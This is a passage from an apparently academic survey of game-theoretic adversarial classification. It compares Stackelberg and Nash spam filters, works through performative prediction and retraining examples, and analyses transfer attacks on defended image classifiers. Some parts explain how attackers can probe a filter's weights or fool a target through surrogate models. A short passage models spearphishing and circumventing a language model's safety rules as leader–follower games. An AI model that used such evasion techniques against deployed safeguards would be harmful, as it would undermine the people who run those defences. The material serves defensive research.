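| Stackelberg, worst-case attacker | 50–8 | 29–0 | 10–39 | 2–57 |
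| Nash logistic regression | 72–0 | 72–0 | 40–6 | – |

The logistic Stackelberg filter also beat the linear one 23–10 and the worst-case one 48–9. As Brückner and Scheffer stress, it won more often than it lost against every other method, but its lead over the Nash filter is only two wins, and 50 of their 80 comparisons showed no significant difference. Against all six opponents together, the Nash filter has the better record, with 288 wins and 41 losses compared with 243 and 62. The results are therefore good evidence for anticipating an attacker, but they don't favor modeling the moves as either sequential or simultaneous.

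The number of wins also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Each significance test compares filters trained on different random draws of 400 from the same 4,000 emails, so a win means that the result does not depend much on which emails were drawn, not that another provider would see the same result. The 20 blocks of a collection also share the same 20 sets of filters, so the 80 comparisons are closer to four case studies than to 80 separate experiments.

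The F-measure is another weakness. Benfield and colleagues point out that when most mail is spam, a filter that blocks everything gets a high score. According to Brückner, between 65% and 77% of the mail in each collection was spam. Blocking everything would therefore score between 0.79 and 0.87. The filters' scores on the provider's mail ranged from about 0.75 to 0.95, so some of the weaker filters may have been no more useful than blocking everything.

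### When the advantage shrinks

On the TREC collection, most methods did about equally well. Brückner and Scheffer think this is because the mail covers only three months, so the training and test messages were nearly alike. This fits the idea that the game-based filters help when mail changes.

They also varied the number of training emails from 50 to 3,200, using the provider's mail. The linear and logistic Stackelberg filters and the Nash filter beat ordinary training most clearly with few training emails, and the gap narrowed as the number grew. The linear Stackelberg filter was clearly the fastest of the game-based methods, as expected, since its attacker's reply has a simple formula. For the Nash filters, Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer found in 2012 that the line-search solver took up to 150 times as long as ordinary training.

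Brückner notes that real spam filters learn from millions of emails, more than some of his methods can handle. The main comparison used 400 training emails, far fewer than a large provider would use, and the game-based filters have their largest advantage at that size.

### Choosing the price of an edit

A learner also has to choose ρ, the penalty for an edit, before seeing how senders will behave. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate it from earlier mail. They trained Nash filters on messages from among the 2,000 oldest emails, compared values of ρ on the next 2,000, and checked the results on all later mail.

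The penalty on the attacker for changing data had almost no effect on the filter's score on the second batch but a much stronger effect on its score on later mail, because even the newest training data were too different from that mail. Brückner and colleagues therefore fixed the penalty at 8 for Nash logistic regression and 2 for the Nash support vector machine, values that had generally worked best on the second batch. The learner's own parameter λ was easier to estimate this way.

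The 2011 comparison has the same problem because it chose both parameters by cross-validation, which trains on part of the 400 messages and tests on the rest. All the messages date from the same period, so they cannot show how much senders will change their mail later.

With these fixed values, Nash logistic regression beat the ordinary support vector machine 57–8 and logistic regression 59–5. The Nash support vector machine did slightly better against the same two methods, winning 65–2 and 71–2, and beat Nash logistic regression 30–22.

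In his thesis, Brückner compared the Stackelberg filters with the same ordinary filters. The logistic version won 63–5 and 68–5, much like the two Nash filters. He left the Nash filter out of that table, so the 16–14 result from 2011 remains the only direct comparison between the two games. Among the ordinary filters, logistic regression beat the support vector machine 44–6 on these four collections in 2011 but lost 2–40 in 2012. The reversal may be due to different tuning, and it suggests that the exact counts depend heavily on such details.

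### A simulated attacker who plays the equilibrium

Real spam senders may not play a Nash equilibrium, so Brückner and colleagues also simulated one who does. The learner and the sender each received a different sample of 400 old emails. The sender computed the equilibrium edits for its own sample, and the learner's filters then had to classify the messages with and without those edits. These are the average F-measures over 100 repetitions:

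| Collection | Unedited: ordinary | Unedited: Nash | Edited: ordinary | Edited: Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Private | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

Both filters here use logistic regression. On the provider's mail, the Nash filter does worse than the other by 0.033 if the sender does nothing, and better by 0.013 if the sender plays the equilibrium. By these averages, the Nash filter is the better choice only if the chance of such an attack is above about 70%. On the mailing-list and TREC mail, the threshold is about 14%. The Nash support vector machine had a smaller loss on the provider's mail, 0.016, and a gain of 0.011.

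This sender never sees the deployed filter. The edits used to test the ordinary filter are designed for a game against the Nash filter, so they may miss the ordinary filter's weakest points. A follower in a Stackelberg game would compute a separate reply to each filter, and the ordinary filter would probably do worse than it did here.

### How many words the simulated sender changes

Brückner and Scheffer's full count of edits for the logistic Stackelberg filter shows how strongly the price matters. The numbers are averages per message:

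| Price ρ | Spam: added | Spam: deleted | Legitimate: added | Legitimate: deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14.6 | 17.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 9.9 | 11.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 64 | 7.1 | 8.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 256 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1,024 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The same penalty ρ on changing messages can lead to very different amounts of editing. In the Nash game with ρ = 8, the sender added an average of 8.6 words to each spam message in the mailing-list collection but 24.3 in the private one. Brückner attributes such differences to the learner's λ, which he tuned separately for each collection.

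The counts for the Nash game also add up fractions of words. A count of twenty added words could mean that 200 words were each added a tenth of a time, which no real sender could do. This makes it hard to choose a realistic penalty for changes by asking how many words a spammer would be willing to change.

### What stored mail can show

Senders wrote the spam in these collections in response to the filters that providers were using at the time. The filters under test were never deployed, so senders could not adapt to them, and every filter faced the same later messages. The tests therefore measure how well a filter handles changes in the mail, but they don't measure whether committing to a particular filter changes how senders behave.

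Such tests could even rank filters in the wrong order. In the invented example with three filters, the link filter is the best commitment because it discourages senders from rewriting their messages. But if the provider had collected its test mail while using the word filter, that mail would consist of rewritten messages. On those, the link filter has a loss of 5 and the word filter a loss of 4, so the test would rank the word filter above the link filter.

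There is some evidence that spam did adapt to filters in general. *Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics* (2012) describes one feature of spam that moved almost steadily over ten quarters toward its value in legitimate mail, which hardly changed. But spam also changes for other reasons, such as when spammers have a new product to sell.

Brückner also tested a version in which the learner moves last. The learner saw 400 unlabeled messages from each later block and gave more weight to old training messages that resembled them. This significantly improved on ordinary logistic regression only on the mailing-list collection. He suggests that new spam may be too different from the old. For example, if old spam advertised watches and new spam advertises drugs, no weighting of the old messages would make them resemble the new ones.

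That explanation also poses a problem for the game-based filters, since they too represent future spam as edited versions of old spam. Perhaps they do better partly because training against edits keeps a filter from relying too much on a few words, regardless of what senders do later. The larger gains with small training sets would fit this. Training another filter on random edits of the same size would help to separate the two explanations, but none of the experiments from 2009 to 2012 included such a filter.

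The tests also never retrain a filter as new mail arrives. The last messages in the mailing-list collection were sent seven years after the first, and a real provider would have updated its filter many times in that period.

### Later re-runs

Benfield and colleagues re-ran the 2011 model in 2024 and 2025 but did not repeat the comparison with the Nash filter. In the 2024 tests, ordinary logistic regression got steadily worse on later years of email, as expected if the email was changing over time.

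The dates on the emails may be unreliable. In 2009, Brückner and Scheffer wrote that they could not use a standard TREC collection, which they did not name, because the delivery dates of its spam were fabricated. Benfield and colleagues combined the 2006 and 2007 TREC collections and sorted the mail by year, from 1993 on. The 2007 collection covers only three months, so the mail from earlier years presumably comes from the 2006 collection. If the 2006 collection is the one with fabricated dates, the results by year are poor evidence about drift.

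*A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation* (2025) extends the spam game to four public collections, including both of these. It too computes senders' replies from an assumption about what they want.

There is no known field test in which a provider deployed a Stackelberg filter and recorded how senders responded. Brückner worked with developers at Strato, the web-hosting company that funded his research, to implement his algorithms, but the experiments in his thesis all use stored mail. Testing even the one-round game would require one round against a real opponent. Brückner says he did not model repeated games partly because they are hard to evaluate, since a test would require several such rounds.

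## When the order of moves changes the best classifier

The logistic Stackelberg filter and the Nash filter performed almost equally on stored email, where senders could not react to either one. An example with one message and one weight shows the difference between them more clearly.

### One message and one weight

A spam message has a single feature, x = 1, and the filter has a single weight w. The learner wants the score wẋ to equal 1 and minimizes

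½(wẋ − 1)² + w²/8

The sender wants a low score and minimizes

wẋ + (ẋ − 1)²

This is the spam game with squared error for the learner, a linear loss for the attacker, λ = ¼ and ρ = 2. The attacker's best response is ẋ = 1 − w/2, so a larger weight w leads to a larger edit.

A learner who ignores the sender trains on the original message, gets w = 0.8 and expects a cost of 0.1. In the simultaneous game, the learner takes the edited message as given, and the best weight against it is ẋ/(ẋ² + ¼). The two best responses agree only at w = 1 and ẋ = ½, the Nash equilibrium. A learner who leads puts the sender's reply into its own cost:

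½(w − w²/2 − 1)² + w²/8

This is lowest at w ≈ 0.687, and the sender then chooses ẋ ≈ 0.656. The table shows the learner's cost with each weight against three kinds of sender:

| Weight | Sender sees w and replies | Sender plays ẋ = ½ without looking | Sender edits nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.687 (Stackelberg) | 0.210 | 0.274 | 0.108 |
| 0.8 (ignores the sender) | 0.215 | 0.260 | 0.100 |
| 1 (Nash) | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.125 |

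Each weight is the best one against a different sender. Against a sender who sees the weight before changing the message, the Nash weight does worse than the weight that ignores the sender. The Nash learner expects only half of the feature to be left in the message, so it gives the feature a larger weight, and that larger weight makes it worthwhile for the sender to remove so much.

If the sender looks with probability p and otherwise plays ẋ = ½, the Stackelberg weight beats the Nash weight only when p is above about 38%. When p is between about 22% and 72%, the weight of 0.8 beats both, but only because it lies between them.

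How much the order matters depends on the price of editing. These are the results when the sender sees the filter:

| Price ρ | Nash: weight, cost | Stackelberg: weight, cost | Ignoring the sender: weight, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.767, 0.411 | 0.429, 0.308 | 0.8, 0.433 |
| 2 | 1, 0.250 | 0.687, 0.210 | 0.8, 0.215 |
| 4 | 0.913, 0.148 | 0.820, 0.145 | 0.8, 0.145 |

When the attacker's penalty for editing data is low, moving first reduces the learner's loss by a quarter compared with the Nash equilibrium. When the penalty is 4, moving first reduces the loss by only about 2%, and a learner that doesn't use game theory does practically as well.

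### Why a leader chooses differently

A small change in w affects the learner's cost in two ways. It changes the score of the message as it stands, and it changes the message, because the sender replies differently. The derivative of the learner's cost L therefore has two parts:

∂L/∂w + (∂L/∂ẋ)·(dẋ/dw)

The second part is the interaction term. A Nash learner sets only the first part to zero. At w = 1 and ẋ = ½, the learner's loss falls as the message keeps more of the feature (∂L/∂ẋ = −½), but the sender removes half a unit more of the feature for each unit of weight added (dẋ/dw = −½). The interaction term is therefore ¼, so lowering the weight by 0.01 reduces the learner's loss by about 0.0025.

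If the interaction term is zero at the Nash equilibrium, small changes in the weight w don't help a learner who moves first. The term is zero if the sender's reply does not depend on w, or if small changes in the reply do not affect the learner's loss.

The leader's best weight and the Nash weight can also coincide by chance. Suppose the spam harms readers in proportion to how much of the feature it contains, which adds ½ẋ to the learner's cost. This term does not contain w, so the learner's best response to any given message is unchanged and the Nash weight is still 1. But a learner that moves first now has a reason to provoke edits, and the best weight to commit to rises from 0.687 to exactly 1. Nash equilibria depend only on the players' best responses, while a leader's best choice also depends on how changes in the other player's action affect the leader's cost.

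The leader can always commit to the weight it would choose in a pure Nash equilibrium. If the follower has only one best reply to that weight, the reply is the follower's equilibrium action, and the leader's loss is the same as in the equilibrium. The best commitment is therefore at least as good for the leader as any such equilibrium. This argument can fail when the follower has several best replies. For example, a sender who is indifferent between sending a message and giving up might give up in the Nash equilibrium but send the message once the filter is in place.

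The follower can benefit when the learner leads. In the example, the sender's cost falls from 0.750 in the Nash equilibrium to 0.569, because the lighter weight gives the message a lower score with less editing.

### Zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, the attacker picks the edit that is worst for the learner. If that edit is strictly within the attacker's limits, the derivative of the learner's cost with respect to the edit is zero (∂L/∂ẋ = 0), so the interaction term disappears.

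More generally, a pure Nash equilibrium (w*, ẋ*) of a zero-sum game is a saddle point, which means that for every w and ẋ

L(w*, ẋ) ≤ L(w*, ẋ*) ≤ L(w, ẋ*)

The left inequality means that the learner's loss with w* is never more than L(w*, ẋ*). The right one means that an attacker who plays ẋ* can make the loss at least that large for any other weights. Seeing the filter therefore gives the attacker no advantage, and w* is the best choice whether the learner moves before the attacker or at the same time.

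For worst-case linear spam filters with a fixed editing budget, the order of moves makes no difference to the best classifier, provided that the loss never rises as the score moves toward the correct side, as with the hinge and logistic losses. With a linear filter, the edits that do at least a given amount of harm to a message form a convex set. The learner's objective is convex in the filter's weights w, so a standard existence theorem guarantees a saddle point if fractional features are allowed. The order starts to matter when the attacker has aims other than maximizing the learner's loss, or when the classifier is not linear.

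In a game without a saddle point, a leader who can only make pure choices is worse off because the follower sees its choice. Suppose a provider can scan either links or attachments, and a spammer hides the sales pitch in one of them. If the provider misses the spam, it loses 1 and the spammer gains 1. The provider always loses 1 if the spammer sees what it scans before hiding the pitch, but loses nothing if it sees where the pitch is before choosing what to scan.

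*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) uses the general form of this inequality to explain why a learner might prefer to follow. In a zero-sum game, following is never worse than leading, and is strictly better if there is no pure equilibrium.

### Committing to a random choice

The provider can do better by flipping a coin for each message. Even if the spammer knows about the coin, the provider catches half of the spam, so its expected loss is ½. Its expected loss is the same in the mixed Nash equilibrium, as Conitzer's result for zero-sum games implies.

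In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) analyzed commitment to mixed strategies in all two-player games with finitely many actions. They found that leadership is an advantage compared with both Nash and correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a pair of actions from a known distribution and privately recommends one to each player, and neither player gains by disobeying.

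In any correlated equilibrium, we can group the possible draws by what the mediator recommends to the follower. Within each group, the leader's actions have certain odds, and the recommended action is the follower's best response to those odds. The leader's overall payoff is an average over the groups, so at least one group gives the leader at least that payoff. The leader can commit to the odds in that group. If the follower's best response to them is unique, the follower will choose the recommended action, and the leader will do at least as well as in the correlated equilibrium without needing a mediator.

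When the follower has more than one best response, a leadership game can have several equilibrium payoffs for the leader. Von Stengel and Zamir therefore compare the set of these payoffs with the leader's equilibrium payoffs in the simultaneous game.

Most of their conclusions fail with three or more players. The spam game has many senders, but each sender's cost depends only on the filter and the sender's own message, so if every sender has a unique reply, the provider can still get its Nash cost by choosing its Nash filter. Problems can arise when senders compete, for instance for the same readers' attention, because one filter could then lead to several equilibria among the senders.

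### How retraining undoes a commitment

Once the sender in the example has settled on ẋ ≈ 0.656, the Stackelberg weight is no longer the best weight for the mail that arrives. A learner who retrains on that mail starts the following sequence:

| | Weight | Cost before the sender reacts | Cost after the sender reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original commitment | 0.687 | – | 0.210 |
| First retraining | 0.964 | 0.184 | 0.241 |
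| Second retraining | 0.999 | 0.241 | 0.250 |

The first retraining improves the filter's performance, but only until the sender reacts. After two rounds, the provider is practically back at the Nash equilibrium. To keep the advantage of leading, the provider would have to leave a filter in place even though its own data show that the filter is suboptimal.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study a more general form of this problem. A prediction is performative if it influences what it predicts. For example, a forecast that a road will be quiet can attract enough drivers to congest it. Let D(w) be the data distribution that results from deploying model w. The model w is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on D(w), and performatively optimal if no other model w′ has a lower loss on D(w′) than w has on D(w). If D(w) comes from an attacker's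 unique best reply, a stable model is the learner's strategy in a Nash equilibrium. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, point out that performatively optimal models correspond to Stackelberg equilibria.

(The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) calls the Stackelberg outcome a Nash equilibrium from which no player has a reason to deviate. The example shows that this is wrong in general, since the learner at 0.687 would gain by moving to 0.964.)

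Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. A feature X is 1 or −1, the forecast probability of heads is ½ + wX, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εwX. With squared error, the stable weight is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal weight is μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ = 0.1, ε = 0.25 and X is 1, the stable model forecasts heads with a probability of about 63%, which matches the true probability. The optimal model forecasts 70% when the true probability is 65%. This overconfidence reduces the expected squared error from 0.232 to 0.230 because a more extreme forecast makes the coin more predictable.

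In *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call these two ways of lowering the loss learning and steering. Learning means fitting the data that the current model produces, and steering means pushing the data toward a distribution that is easier to predict. In the spam example, the whole advantage of leading comes from steering. Moving from the Nash weight to the Stackelberg weight raises the loss on the current message by about 0.024, but it also leads the sender to leave more of the feature in place, which lowers the loss by about 0.065.

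Perdomo and colleagues also prove that retraining converges under certain conditions. Suppose that changing the weights by one unit moves the data by at most ε on average, that the loss curves upward in the weights at a rate of at least m, and that moving the data by one unit changes the gradient by at most b. Each retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εb/m, so retraining converges if this number is below 1. In the spam example with weights between 0 and 1, the number is 1, so the theorem does not guarantee convergence, although retraining does converge.

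Repeated retraining can converge to the worst available model. In an example by Miller and colleagues, the data consist of a single number z that depends on the model's weight w. With suitable constants, z = 0.75w and the loss is w²/2 − wz. The best weight for a given z is z itself, so each retraining shrinks the weight by a quarter and it approaches zero. But the loss after the data respond is −w²/4, which is highest at w = 0.

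The learner could not tell this from its data. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, a learner can check whether a model is stable by retraining on current data and seeing whether another model does better, but current data generally don't show how a different model would do after people respond to it. In the spam example, a provider at the Nash equilibrium sees only messages with ẋ = ½, for which w = 1 is the best weight. To discover that w = 0.687 would do better, it would have to try other weights or model the sender's replies.

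### The faster player follows

In the retraining example, the sender reacts only to the current filter. A sender who knows that the filter will soon change has a reason to think ahead. Zrnic and colleagues argue that the roles of leader and follower depend on how often each side updates.

If a spam filter stays in place for months, senders do best by tailoring their messages to it, so the learner leads. If the learner retrains the filter every few hours and senders change their messages once a week, each message is used mostly against a filter that has already adapted to it. A rational sender therefore chooses the message that does best after the filter has responded, so the sender leads. Zrnic and colleagues mention a similar case in which ride-sharing drivers logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to react to the apparent shortage, and came back when fares had gone up.

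The paper proves that play approaches the corresponding Stackelberg equilibrium in either case, as long as one side updates much more often than the other. The slower side's average regret must also vanish or, if the learner is slower, it can instead follow a particular method of trying out slightly different models. Fast retraining against a sender who plans ahead can therefore make the sender the leader instead of leading to a Nash equilibrium.

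This need not be bad for the learner. In one of the paper's examples, a learner predicts an outcome by linear regression, and people want high predictions. They can all shift their features by the same vector, of length at most B. If the learner leads, people shift by the full B. If people lead, they know that a larger shift will make the learner rely less on their features, so they never shift by more than 1. With B = 2 and true weights of length 1, the learner's loss above the unavoidable noise is 0.4 if it leads and 0.25 if it follows. People also do better by leading, since they raise their predictions by 0.5 instead of 0.4.

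This result depends on a learner that cannot add a constant to its predictions. Everyone shifts by the same amount, so a learner with a constant term could subtract the effect, whoever moved first. This objection applies less to the paper's second example, logistic regression, because only people with a negative label alter their features, and a constant would affect everyone. There, too, both sides do at least as well when the people lead. In simulations with a budget of 2, both sides clearly preferred that the people lead when 10% or 50% of the labels were positive, but the order made no difference when 90% were. With a budget of 1, the order made no difference at any of the three percentages.

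In the example with one spam message, by contrast, the learner does better by leading. A sender who leads would choose ẋ = ½ again and the learner would respond with w = 1, which would raise the learner's loss from 0.210 to 0.250. The sender's loss would also rise, from 0.569 to 0.750. But Zrnic and colleagues measure the attackers' success by how far the edits move the score, and by that measure the sender would rather face the heavier weight. Which order both sides prefer therefore depends on their loss functions, and a provider should not assume that either leading or following is always better.

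### Models in which the attacker moves first

Some researchers had given the attacker the first move before Brückner and Scheffer published their Stackelberg model. Examples include Liu and Chawla's *A Game Theoretical Model for Adversarial Learning* (2009) and Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton's *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, an early version of a model they published in a journal in 2011.

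In this model, the attacker chooses a transformation to apply to all malicious items, such as spam messages. The learner observes the transformed data and builds the classifier with the lowest expected cost of misclassification. The attacker earns a profit from each malicious item that gets through, minus a penalty for how much the transformation changed it. The attacker anticipates the learner's response and looks for the most profitable transformation.

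Kantarcioglu and colleagues searched for this transformation by simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse option to avoid getting stuck. Their simulated items had six normally distributed features, and an unaltered item that got past the classifier earned the attacker 1. When the learner's penalty was the same for both kinds of misclassification, the attacker earned an average of 0.193 without changing anything. Changing items without penalty raised this to 0.495. With a penalty of 0.2 per unit of change, the best transformation the search found earned only 0.204.

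They conclude that a learner should choose features by how well they work at the equilibrium, which favors features that are hard for attackers to change. They think this is why checking senders' internet addresses and blocking a port that home computers use for outgoing mail reduced spam in 2005, while the value of filtering by words remained in dispute. The simulation supports this reasoning, but it covers only one set of distributions and a limited range of linear transformations. A random search can also miss profitable attacks.

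Kantarcioglu and colleagues describe the equilibrium as the end state of the contest, in which neither side has a reason to change. The learner has no reason to change because it has already responded optimally. The attacker, however, is now in the same position as the learner with the Stackelberg weight, and might profit from a different transformation if the classifier stayed fixed. It refrains only because it expects the learner to retrain before that profit adds up to much.

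Brückner and Scheffer object that an attacker who moves first reveals how future data will differ before the learner has to choose a model, which "contradicts the intuition of an adversarial model-building problem". It also makes the learner's task easy, since the learner only has to train on data the attacker has already altered.

The objection is convincing for a filter that has to classify new kinds of spam as they arrive, because the filter was trained before the first messages of any new campaign were sent. It is less convincing when the provider retrains quickly, because the filter can then learn from a campaign's first messages before it classifies later ones. Which model fits better depends on how much of a campaign gets through before the next update.

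It is more natural for the attacker to move first when the defender is a person reading a message. *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (Zhu, 2025) models spearphishing, in which an attacker writes a deceptive message for a particular recipient. The attacker is the leader, and the recipient reads the message before deciding what to do. Both use large language models, programs that generate text, and each chooses a prompt to guide its model's reasoning. The attacker may not know how the recipient thinks, so it forms a conjecture about how the recipient will respond and adjusts that conjecture to match the responses it observes.

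Zhu also applies this order to attempts to get around a language model's safety rules, with the user as leader and the model as follower. This matches the conversation, in which the user writes first and the model answers. But the developer fixed the model's parameters before the conversation began, and the user can try many prompts against them. When the question is how to train the model, the developer is the leader, like a provider who deploys a spam filter.

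## What the attacker is assumed to know about the deployed model

A leader's choice of classifier can influence the attacker only if the attacker learns something about the classifier. The Stackelberg model assumes that the attacker knows it completely. Brückner and colleagues call this "a pessimistic approximation of reality", because email providers and credit card companies don't publish full descriptions of their security measures.

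The simultaneous game assumes almost as much knowledge as the Stackelberg game, since the attacker must know both cost functions and be able to compute the equilibrium filter from them. A rational attacker therefore knows the filter's weights in both games. The games differ when the learner deploys an unexpected filter. The follower in the Stackelberg game sees it and changes the attack, while the attacker in the simultaneous game still uses the attack prepared for the equilibrium filter.

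### Four levels of knowledge

| What the attacker has | What the attacker can do | Game that fits |
|---|---|---|
| The exact weights | Compute the best reply directly | Stackelberg |
| Answers to queries | Test edits on the deployed model | Stackelberg, if queries are plentiful |
| The training method or similar data | Prepare inputs on a surrogate model | Nash |
| Only the defender's probabilities | Choose the attack that does best on average | Stackelberg with a mixed strategy |

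Attackers have the exact weights if the developer publishes them, or if the filter runs on users' computers and attackers can extract the weights from it. Querying the filter can be almost as useful to them. If a linear filter displays its score, a sender can learn the weight of each word by submitting a message that contains only that word. If the filter displays only its verdict, the sender can still edit a blocked message until it gets through.

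An attacker without access to the model can train a similar model, called a surrogate, and prepare inputs that fool it in the hope that they also fool the target. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, treat these transfer attacks as a simultaneous game because the attacker cannot adapt to the target. They consider transfer attacks the most realistic threat, since companies guard their weights and can limit queries. But an attacker who knows the exact training procedure and data may be able to reproduce the deployed model, and is then effectively a follower.

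In the last row of the table, the defender picks a model at random and the attacker knows only the probabilities. Rota Bulò and colleagues note that an attacker facing a randomized classifier has to make more changes to reach the same expected success rate.

### What disclosure costs an image classifier

Fenaux and colleagues measured the value of one small piece of information, whether the defender's model is trained or equipped to withstand altered images. They ran nine transfer attacks, using 18 image classifiers as surrogates and 163 as targets. The classifiers were built for two standard benchmarks, CIFAR-10 (small images in 10 classes) and ImageNet (larger images in 1,000 classes). The attacks could change each color value by at most 8/255 of its range on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, too little for a person to notice.

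These are the targets' error rates in percent, averaged over the nine attacks. The defended surrogate is the one of median robustness:

| Images | Target | No attack | Undefended surrogate | Defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Undefended | 6.0 | 77.4 | 26.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Defended | 12.3 | 14.8 | 21.3 |
| ImageNet | Undefended | 24.2 | 57.4 | 32.4 |
| ImageNet | Defended | 28.3 | 30.0 | 32.6 |

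On average, attacks work best when the surrogate matches the target. Fenaux and colleagues tested ten defended CIFAR-10 surrogates of very different robustness and found no consistent relation between a surrogate's robustness and the success of its attacks on other defended models.

Earlier benchmarks used only undefended surrogates, which made defended models look safer than they are. On defended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack with an undefended surrogate raised the error rate by 4.6 percentage points, while the best attack with a defended surrogate raised it by 17.2.

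Fenaux and colleagues then turned each attack into a zero-sum game in which the attacker picks a type of surrogate and the defender picks a type of target. For an attack called VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, the error rates are:

| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84 | 36.41 |

If the defender discloses a definite choice of model, the attacker chooses the attack that matches it. The error rate is then 58.16% for an undefended model and 36.41% for a defended one, so the defender picks the defended model.

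If neither side sees the other's choice, no pair of definite choices is stable. The attacker wants to match the defender, and the defender wants to avoid a match. Suppose the defender uses an undefended model with probability q. The attacker is indifferent between the surrogates when

58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q)

which gives q ≈ 0.215. The expected error rate is then 36.07% whichever surrogate the attacker uses. A similar calculation shows that the attacker should use an undefended surrogate about 5% of the time.

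Disclosing a definite choice therefore lowers the defender's accuracy by 0.34 percentage points in this example, or about 17 of the 5,000 test images. Across nine attacks and two sets of images, disclosure lowered accuracy in 11 of 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. In the other seven, the defender's best option was the same definite choice whether or not it was disclosed.

These losses are small, and they mostly shrink further when the attacker can also choose among the nine attacks, as a real attacker would. The loss from disclosure is then zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet.

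Much of the harm from disclosure also has little to do with security, because the error rates include mistakes on unaltered images, and undefended models make fewer of those. With a defended surrogate, VNI-FGSM adds 10.62 points to the error rate of undefended ImageNet models and only 8.07 to that of defended ones. If the game counted only the errors an attack adds, the defender would always use a defended model against this attack and would lose nothing by disclosing that choice. By the same count, disclosure would hurt the defender in only 4 of the 18 cases. A defender can still reasonably minimize total error, but then the benefit of secrecy comes partly from sometimes using the model that is more accurate on unaltered images.

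### Publishing the odds but hiding the draw

Fenaux and colleagues allow the leader only pure strategies in their Stackelberg game. Suppose instead that the ImageNet defender announces that it will use an undefended model 21.5% of the time, then secretly draws a model for each image. An attacker who knows these odds can expect an error rate of 36.07% with either surrogate, the same as in the game where the defender keeps the odds secret. Disclosing the odds therefore does not hurt the defender, as Conitzer's result for zero-sum games implies.

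What hurts the defender is revealing the draw. If the attacker saw which model was in use each time and matched it, the same odds would lead to an error rate of

0.215 × 58.16 + 0.785 × 36.41 ≈ 41.1%

which is worse than always using the defended model. A defender can therefore be open about its policy as long as it keeps each draw secret. This requires running both models and drawing afresh for every image. If it drew once and kept the result for months, attackers could find out which model it was using by trying both kinds of surrogate.

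The attacker may also have only partial information about which model was drawn. In *Leveraging Noisy Observations in Zero-Sum Games*, Athanasakos and Perlaza (2024) study a follower who knows the leader's probabilities and sees the leader's action through noise, and they prove that such a game always has an equilibrium. In the ImageNet example, the benefit of randomizing shrinks gradually as the attacker's hint about each draw becomes more accurate. If the hint is right 60% of the time, the defender should use the undefended model about 15% of the time, which gives an error rate of 36.17%. If the hint is right 90% of the time, the defender should use that model only about 3% of the time, and the error rate is 36.36%.

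### When the attacker may misread the commitment

Outside zero-sum games, a little noise in the follower's observation can have a much larger effect. Bagwell (1995) found in *Commitment and observability in games* that even slight noise eliminates the advantage of moving first.

The argument applies to the invented example with three filters, where the provider's cost is 2 if it visibly commits to the link filter and 4 in the Nash equilibrium. Suppose that senders test the filter before each campaign and that the test misidentifies it 1% of the time. If they are certain that the provider uses the link filter, they will dismiss a result indicating the word filter as an error and leave their messages unchanged. The provider can then lower its cost by 1 by switching to the word filter. The link filter is therefore no longer part of any pure-strategy equilibrium, and only the outcome with a cost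 of 4 remains.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on ignoring mixed strategies. They showed that Bagwell's game also has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small. In the spam example, the provider uses the link filter about 99.5% of the time. Senders leave their messages unchanged if the test points to the link filter, and rewrite them 34% of the time if it points to the word filter. Because the provider occasionally uses the word filter, senders have reason to act on a test that points to it. They rewrite just often enough that the provider gains nothing by switching to the word filter. The provider's expected cost is 2.01, only slightly more than with perfect observation.

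The noisy game has three equilibria, and van Damme and Hurkens use a theory of equilibrium selection to argue that players should end up at the one near the Stackelberg outcome. For games with more players, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger prove in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (1996) that a game with small noise almost always has an outcome close to at least one outcome of the noise-free leader–follower game, but not necessarily to the one the leader wants.

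People in a laboratory behaved more as van Damme and Hurkens predicted. In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) had students play a game like Bagwell's for money, with a new opponent each round. With 1% noise, 13 of 20 leaders made the Stackelberg choice in the first round and 19 of 20 in the fifth. With 10% noise, 7 of 20 made it in the first round and 14 in the fifth. In a separate session of ten rounds, 9 of 11 leaders made it in each of the last three. Followers mostly treated the signal as accurate, and leaders learned to rely on this.

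Real spam senders have even more reason to trust their tests, because they start out unsure which filter they face. The effort or expense of testing could be a bigger problem. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, if observing the leader's action lowers the follower's payoff even slightly, equilibrium payoffs are the same as if the action were unobservable. A sender who is sure what a test will show has no reason to run it, and if no sender tests, the provider has no reason to keep the link filter. The paper also finds that commitment regains its value if players are not perfectly rational.

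### Inferring the odds from past choices

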